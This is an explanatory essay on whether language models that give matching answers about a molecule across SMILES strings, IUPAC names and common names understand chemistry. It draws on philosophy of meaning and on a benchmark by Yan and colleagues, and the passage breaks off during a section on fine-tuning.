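# Does consistency across representations show that a language model understands its subject?

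## What does it mean for a model to be consistent across representations?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Chemists now ask such models questions about molecules, such as whether a compound dissolves in water, whether it is toxic, and what it turns into when it reacts. The same molecule can be written in several chemical notations. A model is consistent across representations to the extent that its answer stays the same when the notation changes and the question does not. Yan, Chen and Cho (2025), in *Inconsistency of LLMs in molecular representations*, hold that a knowledgeable chemist, or a model with true chemical understanding, should draw the same conclusions about a molecule from either of two equivalent notations. It is a further step to conclude that a model understands the molecule if its answer stays the same, or has only learned patterns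 in the text if its answer changes.

### Three notations for aspirin

The common name "aspirin" doesn't show which atoms the molecule contains. An IUPAC name follows rules that the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry maintains, and a chemist who knows the rules can draw the molecule from the name alone. *Aspirin*, an entry in the public chemical database PubChem, gives the IUPAC name 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid. "Benzoic acid" is a ring of six carbon atoms with an acid group attached. "Acetyloxy" is a second small group, attached to the ring through an oxygen atom, and the 2 means that it is on the ring carbon next to the one with the acid group.

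The remaining notation is SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System), which the chemist David Weininger created in 1986. A SMILES string represents a molecule's atoms and bonds in one line of characters. ChEBI, another public database, lists aspirin as *acetylsalicylic acid*, with the SMILES string `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`.

This looks forbidding, but the rules are few. Daylight's *SMILES*, a chapter in the manual of the software company that Weininger co-founded, sets them out. Letters stand for atoms, and atoms that sit side by side in the string share a bond. An equals sign is a double bond. Parentheses enclose a side branch, which hangs on the atom to its left. Lower-case letters mark atoms in an aromatic ring, a flat ring whose atoms share some of their electrons all the way round. A ring has no ends, so the writer cuts one of its bonds to get a line, and puts the same digit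 after the two atoms on either side of the cut. Hydrogen atoms mostly stay out of the string; the reader fills them in from the number of bonds each atom normally forms. Aspirin then comes apart like this:

| Piece of the string | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| `C` | A carbon atom with three hydrogens |
| `C(=O)` | A second carbon, with an oxygen on a double bond as a side branch |
| `O` | The oxygen that joins this group to the ring |
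| `c1ccccc1` | Six aromatic carbons; the two 1s mark the atoms that bond to each other and close the ring |
| `C(=O)O` | The acid group: a carbon with one oxygen on a double bond and another that carries a hydrogen |

Counting the atoms in the string gives nine carbons, four oxygens and eight implied hydrogens, which matches the formula C9H8O4 in the ChEBI record. The string also encodes what the 2 in the IUPAC name indicates, that the two groups are attached to neighbouring ring atoms. The linking oxygen comes just before the first ring atom, the acid group comes just after the last, and the digits in the string show that those two ring atoms are bonded to each other.

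### Many strings, one molecule

A writer can also start from the acid end and get `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O`, which lists the same atoms and bonds as before in a different order. Under Daylight's rules, the writer can start from any atom, and can also write the ring with capital letters and alternating double bonds instead of lower-case letters.

Databases differ in which string they use for the same molecule. PubChemLite lists aspirin as `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`, with the ring in capitals. The record at NCATS, a United States government research centre, ends in `C(O)=O` instead of `C(=O)O`. The chemical supplier Sigma-Aldrich combines that ending with a lower-case ring. With ChEBI's version, that makes four strings in ordinary use for one common drug, and none of them starts from the acid.

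Canonicalisation is the usual remedy. It means converting every equivalent notation into one standard form before doing anything else with it. Daylight illustrates it with ethanol, the alcohol in drinks: `OCC`, `C-C-O` and `C(O)C` all go in, and `CCO` comes out each time. O'Boyle (2012), in *Towards a Universal SMILES representation*, sets out how such a procedure runs:

1. The software reads the string and rebuilds the molecule as a network of atoms and bonds.
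2. It gives each atom a number that depends on the atom's place in the network and never on the order in which someone typed it.
3. It walks through the network from the lowest-numbered atom. At a fork it takes double and triple bonds before single ones, and lower numbers before higher.
4. It writes down the atoms in the order of the walk.

Since the numbering ignores the original string, every valid string for aspirin leads to the same walk.

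A SMILES string is canonical only for a given piece of software. Weininger's published procedure left out stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, and Daylight did not publish its later algorithm. Other developers wrote their own algorithms, and O'Boyle notes that these all differed from one another. For example, PubChem's archived record for aspirin labels the string with the capital-letter ring "Canonical SMILES". *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) also uses canonical strings, for a set of test questions about drugs, but writes aspirin with the lower-case ring.

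Canonicalisation lets a tester check that two SMILES strings denote the same molecule. It can also make a program consistent. A program that canonicalises its input first will receive the same string for every SMILES spelling of aspirin, so its answers cannot depend on the spelling, barring randomness in later steps. Names require other methods. To convert the IUPAC name to SMILES, software has to apply the naming rules in reverse, and to convert "aspirin" it needs a dictionary.

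### What the model receives

A chemist who reads any of these notations can sketch the structure and reason from the sketch. A language model instead starts from tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Before the model runs, a separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into these chunks and replaces each with a number. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025) describes tokens as the elementary units for which a model learns embeddings, the lists of values that represent the tokens inside the model.

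Most tokenizers are built from general text, so they split SMILES strings in ways that have little to do with chemistry. In *The Tokenization Bottleneck*, Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues (2025) give the example of toluene, a ring of six carbons with one more carbon attached. The tokenizer of Llama 3, a general-purpose model from Meta, splits its string, `Cc1ccccc1`, into `Cc`, `1`, `cc`, `ccc`, `1`. The first token joins the outside carbon to a ring atom, and the other ring atoms are in two unequal groups. In another example, the closing parenthesis of a side branch shares a token with the ring atom after it. The median SMILES string in the paper's collection was 41 tokens long. When the researchers added common chemical fragments to the vocabulary, the median for the same molecules fell to 10 and toluene became a single token.

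The three notations for aspirin have almost no text in common. The word "aspirin" and the SMILES string share no characters. The IUPAC name and the SMILES string share only the lower-case c, which is an ordinary letter in the name and a ring carbon in the SMILES string. "Aspirin" and "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid" share the letters a, i and n, but no two-letter sequence. Nothing in the text itself shows that all three represent the same molecule. If a model treats them alike, either its training has linked them or it works out the structure as it reads. Two SMILES strings for aspirin usually overlap more, though writing the ring with capital letters in one of them removes much of that overlap.

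### Properties of the text and properties of the molecule

A surface feature is a property of the text, and it can change while the thing described stays the same. The name "aspirin" has 7 characters, for example, while ChEBI's SMILES string for it has 21. An intrinsic property belongs to the thing described and does not depend on how anyone writes it. One example is aspirin's solubility, which Sigma-Aldrich gives as about 3 milligrams per millilitre of water at 25 °C. Some intrinsic properties are easier to read from the text than others. Anyone can count aspirin's carbon atoms in the SMILES string, but finding the solubility takes either a remembered fact or a good deal of chemistry.

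A model is invariant when it gives the same output after the input changes in a way that should not matter. A model that calls aspirin soluble under both its common name and its SMILES string is invariant in that instance. Sensitivity means giving a different output when the change should matter. Adding one `C` to the end of PubChemLite's string for aspirin produces the string in PubChemLite's *Methyl acetylsalicylate*, a different compound (C10H10O4) in which a methyl group replaces the acid's hydrogen. A model that can tell whether a molecule contains a free acid group should say that aspirin has one and methyl acetylsalicylate does not.

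Rewriting ChEBI's string for aspirin from the acid end changes the character in 9 of its 21 positions but still describes the same molecule, while adding a single letter makes it describe a different one. The size of the change in the text therefore doesn't show whether the answer should change. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards self-consistency, covers both cases by requiring that when two inputs stand in some relation, the outputs stand in a corresponding relation. For a paraphrase, the corresponding relation is sameness of meaning, and for a counterfactual (an input altered so that the facts differ), it may well be a difference. Invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers yes to every question about every molecule is perfectly invariant, even though it has no sensitivity to changes in the facts.

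### Measuring consistency and accuracy

Consistency is the share of cases in which a model gives the same answer to the same question in two equivalent notations. For example, the question might be whether more than 1 milligram of aspirin dissolves in a millilitre of water at room temperature. If the model answers yes both when the question uses aspirin's common name and when it uses the SMILES string, that is one match. A model with matches for 60 of 100 molecules has a consistency of 60%. Accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct, and the correct answer for aspirin is yes.

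A model that answers no in both notations is consistent about aspirin but wrong both times. A model can also be equally accurate in both notations without being consistent. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that two models can each score 50% without sharing a single answer. Similarly, one model could answer correctly for half the molecules when it reads their names and for the other half when it reads SMILES. On yes-or-no questions, its accuracy would then be 50% in each notation and its consistency would be zero.

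What counts as the same answer depends on the question. For yes-or-no questions, Yan and colleagues count identical answers. For numbers, such as solubilities, they average the squared difference between the two predictions over the molecules, so a lower figure means closer agreement. If the question asks for the product of a reaction, the answer is itself a molecule, which can be written in several ways. Comparing the raw text would count `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` and `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O` as a disagreement, although both are aspirin. Canonicalising the answers first prevents that mistake.

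The notations also have to be equivalent, which is easy to get wrong. Many molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that can behave differently in the body. The SMILES marks for handedness are optional, and Daylight treats their absence as "not specified". If the name specifies the handedness and the string doesn't, the name gives more information, so different answers may be justified. Aspirin avoids this problem because NCATS lists it as achiral, meaning it has no left-handed and right-handed forms.

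### Three things that go by the name of consistency

Researchers do not agree on what "consistency" means. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed work from 2019 to 2025 and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. In work on molecules, three meanings are easy to confuse.

Agreement across notations is the kind of consistency defined above. Novikova and colleagues write the general requirement as f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same thing. Here f is the model, X might be the word "aspirin", and Y might be its SMILES string. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) states the same requirement for ordinary language, that rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the meaning of the answer.

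Consistency across representations is different from agreement on repeated sampling, where the tester keeps the notation fixed and asks the identical question several times. Answers can differ because a model produces probabilities for the next token, and the software around it often picks among the candidates at random. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, Hong and Madireddy call the effect of changing the SMILES string used to write a molecule "input uncertainty" and the variation in answers to a repeated question "output uncertainty."

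Either kind of agreement can occur without the other. If the software always takes the most likely token, the aspirin question should get the same answer every time in one notation, but may get a different answer in another. Conversely, suppose a model answers yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time, regardless of notation. A single comparison between two notations will still show a disagreement in 48% of cases (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A test of consistency across notations therefore has to turn off the random choice of tokens or repeat each question often enough to account for it.

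The last meaning concerns internal states, the numerical activations inside a model while it processes a text. Researchers with access to these numbers can measure how similar they are when the model reads "aspirin" and when it reads the SMILES string. Saadi and Wang compare both internal states and answers. A model can have similar states but give different answers, or have different states but give the same answer. For example, very different states can both lead to "yes", because a yes-or-no answer reduces thousands of numbers to one word.

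Agreement across notations is the subject here, and "consistency" without further qualification means that alone.

### What agreement shows, and what disagreement shows

Yan and colleagues ask whether models understand the intrinsic chemistry of molecules or merely exploit surface patterns in the text, and they tested this by giving models the same reactions in SMILES and in IUPAC names. This test raises two questions. If a model calls aspirin soluble in all three notations, does that show that it understands the molecule, or could something much simpler have produced the agreement? If it answers yes to "aspirin" and no to `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`, does that show that it lacks the chemistry, or only that it reads one of the notations badly?

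Someone can answer yes to either of these questions and no to the other. Yan and colleagues start from the principle that a reasoner who understands the molecule will give matching answers. If so, mismatched answers count against understanding, but matching answers do not prove it, because the principle does not rule out other reasons for answers to match. How strongly matching answers support understanding depends partly on what one takes understanding to be.

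The inference from disagreement also has a condition. Yan and colleagues limit their principle to a "familiar, chemically equivalent representation family". Software can check whether notations are equivalent, but whether they are familiar depends on the reader. A pharmacist who has never learnt SMILES can talk sensibly about aspirin but not about its SMILES string, and this doesn't show that the pharmacist is ignorant of what aspirin does. A model trained on few SMILES strings may be in a similar position.

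## Why might consistency be a sign of understanding?

A pharmacist who knows that aspirin can irritate the stomach will say so whether a customer asks about "aspirin" or about "acetylsalicylic acid". The case for treating consistency as a sign of understanding generalises from examples like this one. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An intrinsic property, such as solubility, belongs to the molecule, so it stays the same when the notation changes.
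2. Someone who answers from knowledge of the property will give the same answer in every notation they can read.
3. Someone who answers from surface features of the text will give different answers when the text changes.
4. To answer from knowledge of the property is to understand the molecule, at least in that respect.
5. So matching answers count in favour of understanding, and mismatched answers count against it.

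### Where the argument can fail

Premise 1 is rarely a problem. It would fail for questions such as how many characters the string has, but a tester can avoid those.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, because matching answers support understanding only if a reader who went by the text would probably have given mismatched ones. But different texts can lead to the same answer. A model might have learned separately what usually follows the word "aspirin" and what usually follows aspirin's SMILES string, and so answer "soluble" both times. The premise is therefore true only as a tendency, and matching answers are only as strong a sign of understanding as that tendency is reliable.

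The case against a model with mismatched answers depends on premise 2, which is safer but covers only notations that the reader can read. A mismatch by itself therefore shows only that the model failed in at least one notation. Yan and colleagues go further and take persistent mismatches to suggest that models rely more on superficial text patterns than on the underlying chemistry. This also assumes that a model must be doing one or the other, whichever notation it reads. They compare the models to image classifiers that go by an object's texture instead of its shape, so that a trivial change in the surface changes the label. The misleading cue is known in that example, but a mismatch between two notations doesn't show what misleading cue the model used, if any.

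### How physicists and students sort problems

The argument assumes that some people respond to what a problem is about and others to how it looks on the page. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, found such a division. They gave 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook, printed on cards, to eight advanced PhD students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without using pencil and paper, each person grouped the cards by how they would solve the problems, then sorted them again.

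The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike. All eight grouped two problems about rotating disks together, and seven did the same with two problems about blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped problems by the physical law that solves them. Six of the eight grouped together two problems that look very different but can both be solved using conservation of energy.

For a second study, the researchers wrote 20 new problems in which the same objects, such as springs or inclined planes, appeared in problems governed by different laws. Two of the problems were identical except for the question at the end. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted entirely by the objects and the wording. He labelled two problems "Conservation of Energy" because they mention energy, although both require conservation of momentum. A physics professor disagreed with the researchers'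 classification on one of the 20 problems. A fourth-year physics major fell in between, sorting by the laws but then dividing the force problems by the objects in them. Because these are individuals' sorts, they illustrate the pattern more than they measure it.

The first study supports the idea that people who know a subject attend to what lies beneath the wording. But it also shows that people who go by surface features can be very consistent, since the undergraduates' second sort matched their first about as closely as the PhD students' did. The two groups differed in which changes affected their answers. Sorting problems as an expert does requires both invariance to a change of objects and sensitivity to a change of physical law, and consistency across notations tests only for invariance. Even for invariance the parallel is loose, because the physicists compared different problems, whereas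 a consistency test presents the same molecule twice.

In a later study, *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh gave a similar task to three introductory classes, using some of the original problems, and report findings that contrast with those of Chi and colleagues. In *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, they describe sorting by principle as one of several "proxy predictors" of expertise; consistency is likewise at best a proxy for understanding.

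### Two names for one planet

The philosophical source of the argument is an 1892 essay by the German logician Gottlob Frege. Frege started from a puzzle about identity. "The morning star is the morning star" is uninformative, but "the morning star is the evening star" was a discovery, although both phrases stand for the planet Venus. If the meaning of a phrase were just the thing it stands for, the two sentences would be equally informative. So Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing itself, from its sense, the way the expression presents that thing.

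Frege's distinction supports the first premise, because a question about the morning star is a question about Venus, and whatever is true of Venus is true under either name. According to Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, researchers have tested since at least the 1960s whether a program can tell that two expressions, such as a name and a pronoun, refer to the same thing. Porada also found that popular versions of the test differ in what they count as referring to the same thing and rank the same models in different orders, so a good score on one may not carry over to another.

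But the Venus example also exposes a gap in the second premise. An astronomer may understand both "the morning star" and "the evening star" without knowing that they refer to the same planet. That astronomer could know a good deal about the morning star and deny that any of it is true of the evening star. The premise should therefore cover only readers who know, or can work out, that the notations are equivalent.

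How much consistency requires depends on the pair of notations. A reader can work out that two SMILES strings describe the same molecule, but has to have learned which structure "aspirin" refers to. If a model gives mismatched answers to "aspirin" and its SMILES string, it may, like the astronomer, not know that both refer to the same thing. That explanation is less plausible for mismatched answers to two equivalent SMILES strings if the model can read SMILES.

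### Asking a model to rephrase its own questions

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Separating form and meaning*, start from the expectation that a colleague fluent in French and English will give the same answer in both languages when asked whether a statement is true. To test a language model in this way, they had it translate the questions itself. If it produced the German version as a translation of the English one, it should in principle treat the two as equivalent. They call the measure "multisense consistency", using Frege's term "sense" loosely. On two tasks in English, German and Chinese, the consistency of a version of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, ranged from 63% to 86%.

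In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) extended the test to paraphrases and to four European languages besides English, using a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Some questions were about simple facts, and others came from standard tests of language understanding. The researchers also asked the model the identical English question twice to see how much of the disagreement came from randomness alone. The table gives the percentage of matching answers for most of the tasks.

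| Task | Same English wording twice | English paraphrase | German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an Olympic downhill medallist | 88.9 | 61.5 | 59.8–76.9 |
| Give a writer's year of birth | 87.1 | 82.7 | 77.3–81.2 |
| Name the city of a company's headquarters | 97.4 | 91.2 | 84.8–89.4 |
| Decide whether two sentences mean the same | 95.2 | 76.5 | 67.9–82.4 |
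| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 96.0 | 56.3 | 51.2–82.8 |
| Choose the more plausible cause or effect | 96.8 | 85.2 | 85.8–91.0 |
| Answer questions about a passage | 97.1 | not tested | 83.3–85.8 |

In every row, changing the wording or the language produced more disagreement than repeating the same question. Some of the mismatched answers are close to each other. When asked for one company's headquarters, the model answered Issaquah, a small city just outside Seattle, to the original question and Seattle to its own paraphrase. Bad translations explain little of the remaining disagreement. When Ohmer and colleagues kept only the best translations, consistency rose or fell by less than three percentage points. When they replaced the model's translations with reference translations from existing datasets, consistency fell in six of seven cases.

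In another check, which matters more for the argument, they took the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another and translated either the instruction or the sentences into German, leaving the other in English. When only the sentences were in German, 88.5% of the answers still matched, compared with 57.9% when only the instruction was. So most of the disagreement on this task came from how the model interpreted the instruction rather than the sentences. Someone who saw only the combined score of 51.2% could easily have concluded that the model did not understand German sentences.

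There is also some direct evidence that the model's knowledge was tied to particular languages. It tended to do better on questions about a country's writers and companies when asked in that country's language. Its accuracy on Dutch writers, for example, was almost four percentage points higher in Dutch than its average across all the languages. A person who knows when a Dutch novelist was born can normally give the year in any language they speak.

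Ohmer and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5's understanding was still far from consistent or human-like. They write that their method can "primarily provide *negative evidence*", because even a perfectly consistent model might have mastered each form separately. They put more trust in matching wrong answers, since training texts in two languages are unlikely to contain the same error. However, GPT-3.5 was always less consistent on questions it got wrong.

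### Can text alone supply meaning?

Even if a model reached 100% in every notation that chemists use, whether it understood molecules would depend on what understanding is, and philosophers disagree about that.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook written in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to produce answers that a native speaker might have written. Searle concludes that following rules about the shapes of symbols, which is all that a computer program does, is not enough for understanding. He adds that he also answers questions in English, and that both sets of answers look equally good to someone outside the room. If the questions were the same in both languages, his answers would be perfectly consistent, although he would understand only the English ones. On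 Searle's view, then, a program's consistency score would show how good its rules are, not whether it understands.

The best-known reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that understanding may belong to the whole system, including the rulebook, even if the man inside lacks it. Whether or not one accepts that reply, telling Searle a new fact in English will not change his Chinese answers, because nothing connects what he knows to the rulebook. A tester could expose this by supplying information in one language and asking about it in the other. The usual consistency test would miss it, because it asks about facts that may have appeared in both notations in the model's training data.

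Emily Bender and Alexander Koller apply a related doubt to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn that relation. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually takes the place of one of them. It can make small talk, but it fails when the other islander, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, because it has never encountered the things the words stand for.

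The doubt applies to consistency across notations. A SMILES string and an IUPAC name are both forms, so a system could learn the correspondence between them from text alone. On Bender and Koller's account, a perfect consistency score would show that a model has learned which forms go together, but not whether it connects any of them to a substance.

Others think form is a better guide to meaning than this doubt assumes. Ohmer and colleagues cite the view that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which text can reveal. If so, consistency is stronger evidence of understanding, since a concept should have the same relations whichever expression is used for it. The doubt is also somewhat weaker for SMILES, because a SMILES string, unlike an ordinary word, encodes the structure of what it stands for. A model that recovers this structure has learned something true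 about the molecule, even if it has had no other contact with molecules.

### Can behaviour settle the matter?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length and replies by looking up the next line. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence at all. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process that produces it. His objection does not depend on where meaning comes from.

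The machine can be very small if it only has to pass a consistency test. A table with 3,000 entries can answer one question about 1,000 molecules in three notations and get a perfect score. Block's full-sized machine is logically possible, but nobody could build it, so his argument doesn't make good behaviour worthless as evidence. If a model gives matching answers about newly made molecules that no text has described, a stored list of answers becomes a poor explanation. But a tester who argues this way is inferring a process from behaviour, and on Block's account the process matters, not the behaviour.

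Keller and Eisenmann (2026) argue in *Understanding Large Language Models* that we cannot infer how simple a model's mechanism is from the simplicity of its training objective. Sceptics sometimes claim that training a system to predict the next word can yield only memorised patterns, which Keller and Eisenmann attribute to misconceptions about optimisation. If they are right, we cannot tell from the training objective whether a consistent model has stored its answers separately for each notation or found something that the notations share.

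### Understanding as an ability

Another school thinks Block asks for too much. Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), ties understanding to skill. He argues that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. One sign that a theory is intelligible to them is that they can see roughly what it implies without doing the exact calculation.

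Kristian Barman and colleagues, de Regt among them, turned this idea into a proposal for a test in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (2024). They treat understanding as the ability to perform certain tasks, and they would examine people and machines by the same standard. Their proposed questions check whether someone can retrieve relevant information, explain why something happens, and infer what would happen if circumstances were different. For aspirin, a tester might ask:

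- What acid group does the molecule contain?
- Why does it dissolve better in alkaline water than in pure water?
- What would become of that effect if a methyl group replaced the acid's hydrogen?

A perfect consistency score would show that a model's performance on such questions does not depend on the notation, but not that the model performs well. A model could recite the same facts about aspirin whichever of the three notations is used and still fail every "why" question. It could also fail the "what if" questions by giving the same answer about the altered molecule as about the original.

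Keller and Eisenmann describe a failure of this second kind in research on whether models can track what other people believe. In a classic test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 often passed the original test but failed to recognise that the belief had changed. Other researchers later found that many such errors disappeared when the text explained that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. The errors came partly from gaps in the model's knowledge of bags, so even a clear failure didn't immediately show which ability was missing.

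Accounts based on ability also allow for more inconsistency. De Regt describes a theory as intelligible in one or more of its representations, so a scientist can find the theory intelligible in one but not in another. On this view, a model that can explain aspirin's chemistry from the IUPAC name but not from SMILES would have a real ability with a limited range. Premise 2 still applies to the model, but a mismatch is a reason to ask where the ability stops rather than to deny that there is one.

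### Understanding as an internal mechanism

Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz agree with Block that the process matters, and they propose to look for it. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms an internal feature that connects the different ways one thing can appear. It understands the state of the world when it links such features according to the facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on separate facts and finds a common rule that generates them.

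A test with several notations is meant to detect something very close to conceptual understanding. If one internal feature responds to "aspirin", to the IUPAC name and to the SMILES string, and the model's answers depend on that feature, then matching answers have the right kind of cause. A perfect score would be a reason to look for such a feature, but only an examination of the model's internal states could confirm it. A poor score wouldn't rule it out either. Beckmann and Queloz stress that models run several mechanisms side by side, so a model might have a good concept of aspirin and still answer some questions by a shortcut.

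Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, sets a higher bar. An internal state can compress statistical regularities in the training data without the system using it as a stand-in for anything. For the richer kind of representation that interests Wu, three things must hold:

- The state stands for some particular feature of the world or of the system itself.
- What the system then does with the state depends on what the state is about.
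- The state can be wrong, and the error counts as one within the system's own organisation, and not only to an outside observer.

Consistency does little to establish the last of these. In the usual test, a researcher asks about "aspirin" and about its SMILES string on separate occasions, then compares the answers. The researcher, rather than the model, notices any conflict. A test closer to Wu's requirement would show the model both notations and both answers, and check whether it treats the conflict as a mistake it has to correct.

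## What happened when models met the same molecule in two notations?

Yan and colleagues gave language models the same chemical reactions in SMILES and in IUPAC names, and counted how often the two answers matched. The general-purpose models of the time almost never gave matching answers. The study appeared as a preprint in December 2024 and was published in *Digital Discovery* in August 2025. The researchers describe it as the first systematic benchmark for this kind of consistency.

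### The tasks and the data

The study used three kinds of task. In forward reaction prediction, the model receives the starting materials and reagents and predicts the product. In retrosynthesis, it receives the product and proposes starting materials. In property prediction, it answers a question about a single molecule, such as whether it can pass from the blood into the brain. Most of the conclusions are based on the two reaction tasks, where a model cannot do well by repeating one common answer, as it can on some yes-or-no properties.

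The reactions and properties came from SMolInstruct, a large collection of chemistry exercises for training language models. It writes these molecules in SMILES, so Yan and colleagues had to find an IUPAC name for each one. They looked for the name in PubChem and, if it wasn't there, used an open-source translation model to generate one from the SMILES string. They then checked the translations with OPSIN, a program that works out a structure from a name, because a wrong name would describe a different molecule. For testing, they drew 300 examples at random from any set that had more than 300.

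One of the paper's own examples is the reduction of a ketone, a molecule in which a carbon between two other carbons has an oxygen on a double bond. In SMILES, the input is:

`COc1ccc2c(c1)C(=O)c1ccccc1CC2.[BH4-].[OH-].[Na+].CCO`

Full stops separate the ingredients. The ketone comes first, then borohydride (which supplies hydrogen), hydroxide, sodium and ethanol. The correct product is the alcohol `COc1ccc2c(c1)C(O)c1ccccc1CC2`, which is written like the ketone but without one equals sign. In the other version, the ketone has a systematic name of more than 70 characters ending in "-one", and the product's name is the same except that it ends in "-ol".

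A model could get this reaction right in both notations by deleting an equals sign in one and changing a suffix in the other, without representing anything about borohydride. The example also shows that a systematic name isn't always easier to read. The molecule contains two benzene rings, but the word "benzene" doesn't appear in its name, which describes a framework of 15 carbon atoms in three rings and lists the positions of six double bonds.

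### How the scoring worked

For each reaction, the scoring uses four answers, because the model has to write the product in both notations whichever one it reads.

| | Writes SMILES | Writes an IUPAC name |
|---|---|---|
| **Reads SMILES** | A | B |
| **Reads IUPAC names** | C | D |

A reaction gets one point if A and C are identical and another if B and D are identical. Consistency is the total number of points divided by twice the number of reactions. For false consistency, Yan and colleagues apply the same formula only to reactions where all four answers are wrong.

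They then correct for chance by subtracting the rate at which two unrelated guesses would match. If p(y) is the share of cases with answer y, that rate is the sum of p(y)² over all the answers. The correction can be large for yes-or-no questions but is tiny for reactions. If all 300 reactions have different products, the rate is 300 × (1/300)², or a third of a percentage point.

Accuracy uses only A and D, where the model answers in the notation it has just read. Consistency also uses B and C, where it must answer in the other notation. A model could give the right product every time in A and D and still have a consistency of zero because it can't switch notations. A low consistency score therefore doesn't show whether the model failed at chemistry or at translating between notations.

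### Near-zero consistency

The general-purpose models included GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o3-mini from OpenAI, Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic, and the smallest Llama 3.1 from Meta. Yan and colleagues also tested LlaSMol-Mistral, a model that other researchers had trained on SMolInstruct. On the 300 forward reactions, chance-corrected consistency ranged from 0% to 1%, where 1% is equivalent to about three matching reactions.

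The general-purpose models were more accurate with IUPAC names than with SMILES. The researchers think this is probably because training data such as scientific articles, patents and Wikipedia contain more IUPAC names, which gives the models a "familiarity advantage". If so, the test does not clearly meet the researchers' condition that both notations be familiar. Reasoning models such as o1-preview were more accurate than the others but not correspondingly more consistent.

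LlaSMol-Mistral showed the opposite pattern, with much higher accuracy on SMILES. On an existing benchmark that the paper cites, it predicted the right product from SMILES for 63.3% of reactions. Its training data, SMolInstruct, included both reactions and exercises in converting names to SMILES and back, yet the training did not improve its accuracy on reactions written in names. Yan and colleagues conclude that current models fail to develop an intrinsic understanding of the equivalence between notations. The result supports that claim about equivalence, but does not show how much chemistry the model had learned from SMILES.

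### Why the scores may understate what the models knew

Yan and colleagues also tested translation separately, and o3-mini translated only 0.3% of molecules correctly. They take this as a sign that it had learned no alignment between the notations. But a model that cannot translate will hardly ever produce matching answers under this scoring, however good its chemistry is, so failure to translate could explain o3-mini's low consistency.

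Another test of o3-mini's ability to translate produced very different results. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) asked the model to write IUPAC names from SMILES strings. On one set of molecules, it named about 33% correctly at its lowest reasoning setting and about 80% at the medium and high settings. It did less well on 100 molecules sampled from ZINC, a database of compounds, where at the high setting it named 16 correctly from both the canonical string and a randomly reordered one. The two studies used different molecules, so their scores are not directly comparable, but these results make it unlikely that o3-mini had learned no connection between SMILES and names.

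The prompts may have contributed to the low scores. The reaction prompts ended with "Please output the product directly", which discourages a model from listing the reactive groups or converting a name to SMILES before it answers. This would have hampered GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus most, because OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer and could still take intermediate steps there.

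Exact matching is also a strict standard. Two predicted products that differ by a single atom count as a mismatch, just as two unrelated molecules would. Equivalent ways of writing the same product may also count as mismatches, because the paper defines a match as identical outputs and does not mention converting them to a standard form first. Its software list does include RDKit, a chemistry toolkit that can do this for SMILES. The problem is harder to avoid with names. For example, aspirin can appear as "2-acetyloxybenzoic acid" or "2-(acetyloxy)benzoic acid", and a text comparison would count these as different.

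These scores are out of date because GPT-4, o1-preview and o3-mini are several generations old. Later results include those in *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026), which compares nine notations, and *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (2026). The attempts to repair the inconsistency remain more relevant because they test what happens when researchers control how a model learns the two notations.

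### Training on matched pairs

If the general-purpose models were inconsistent because they had seen more of one notation than the other, balanced training should help. Yan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned several smaller existing models, training them further on examples in which every molecule had both a SMILES string and an IUPAC name. An S or I at the end of each reaction specified which notation the model should answer in, and the two letters were equally common.

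The models were Mistral 7B, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, and CodeT5, a small model designed for computer code. Most trained on about 80,000 examples. CodeT5 did best on both reaction tasks, which the researchers tentatively attributed to its architecture and tokenizer.

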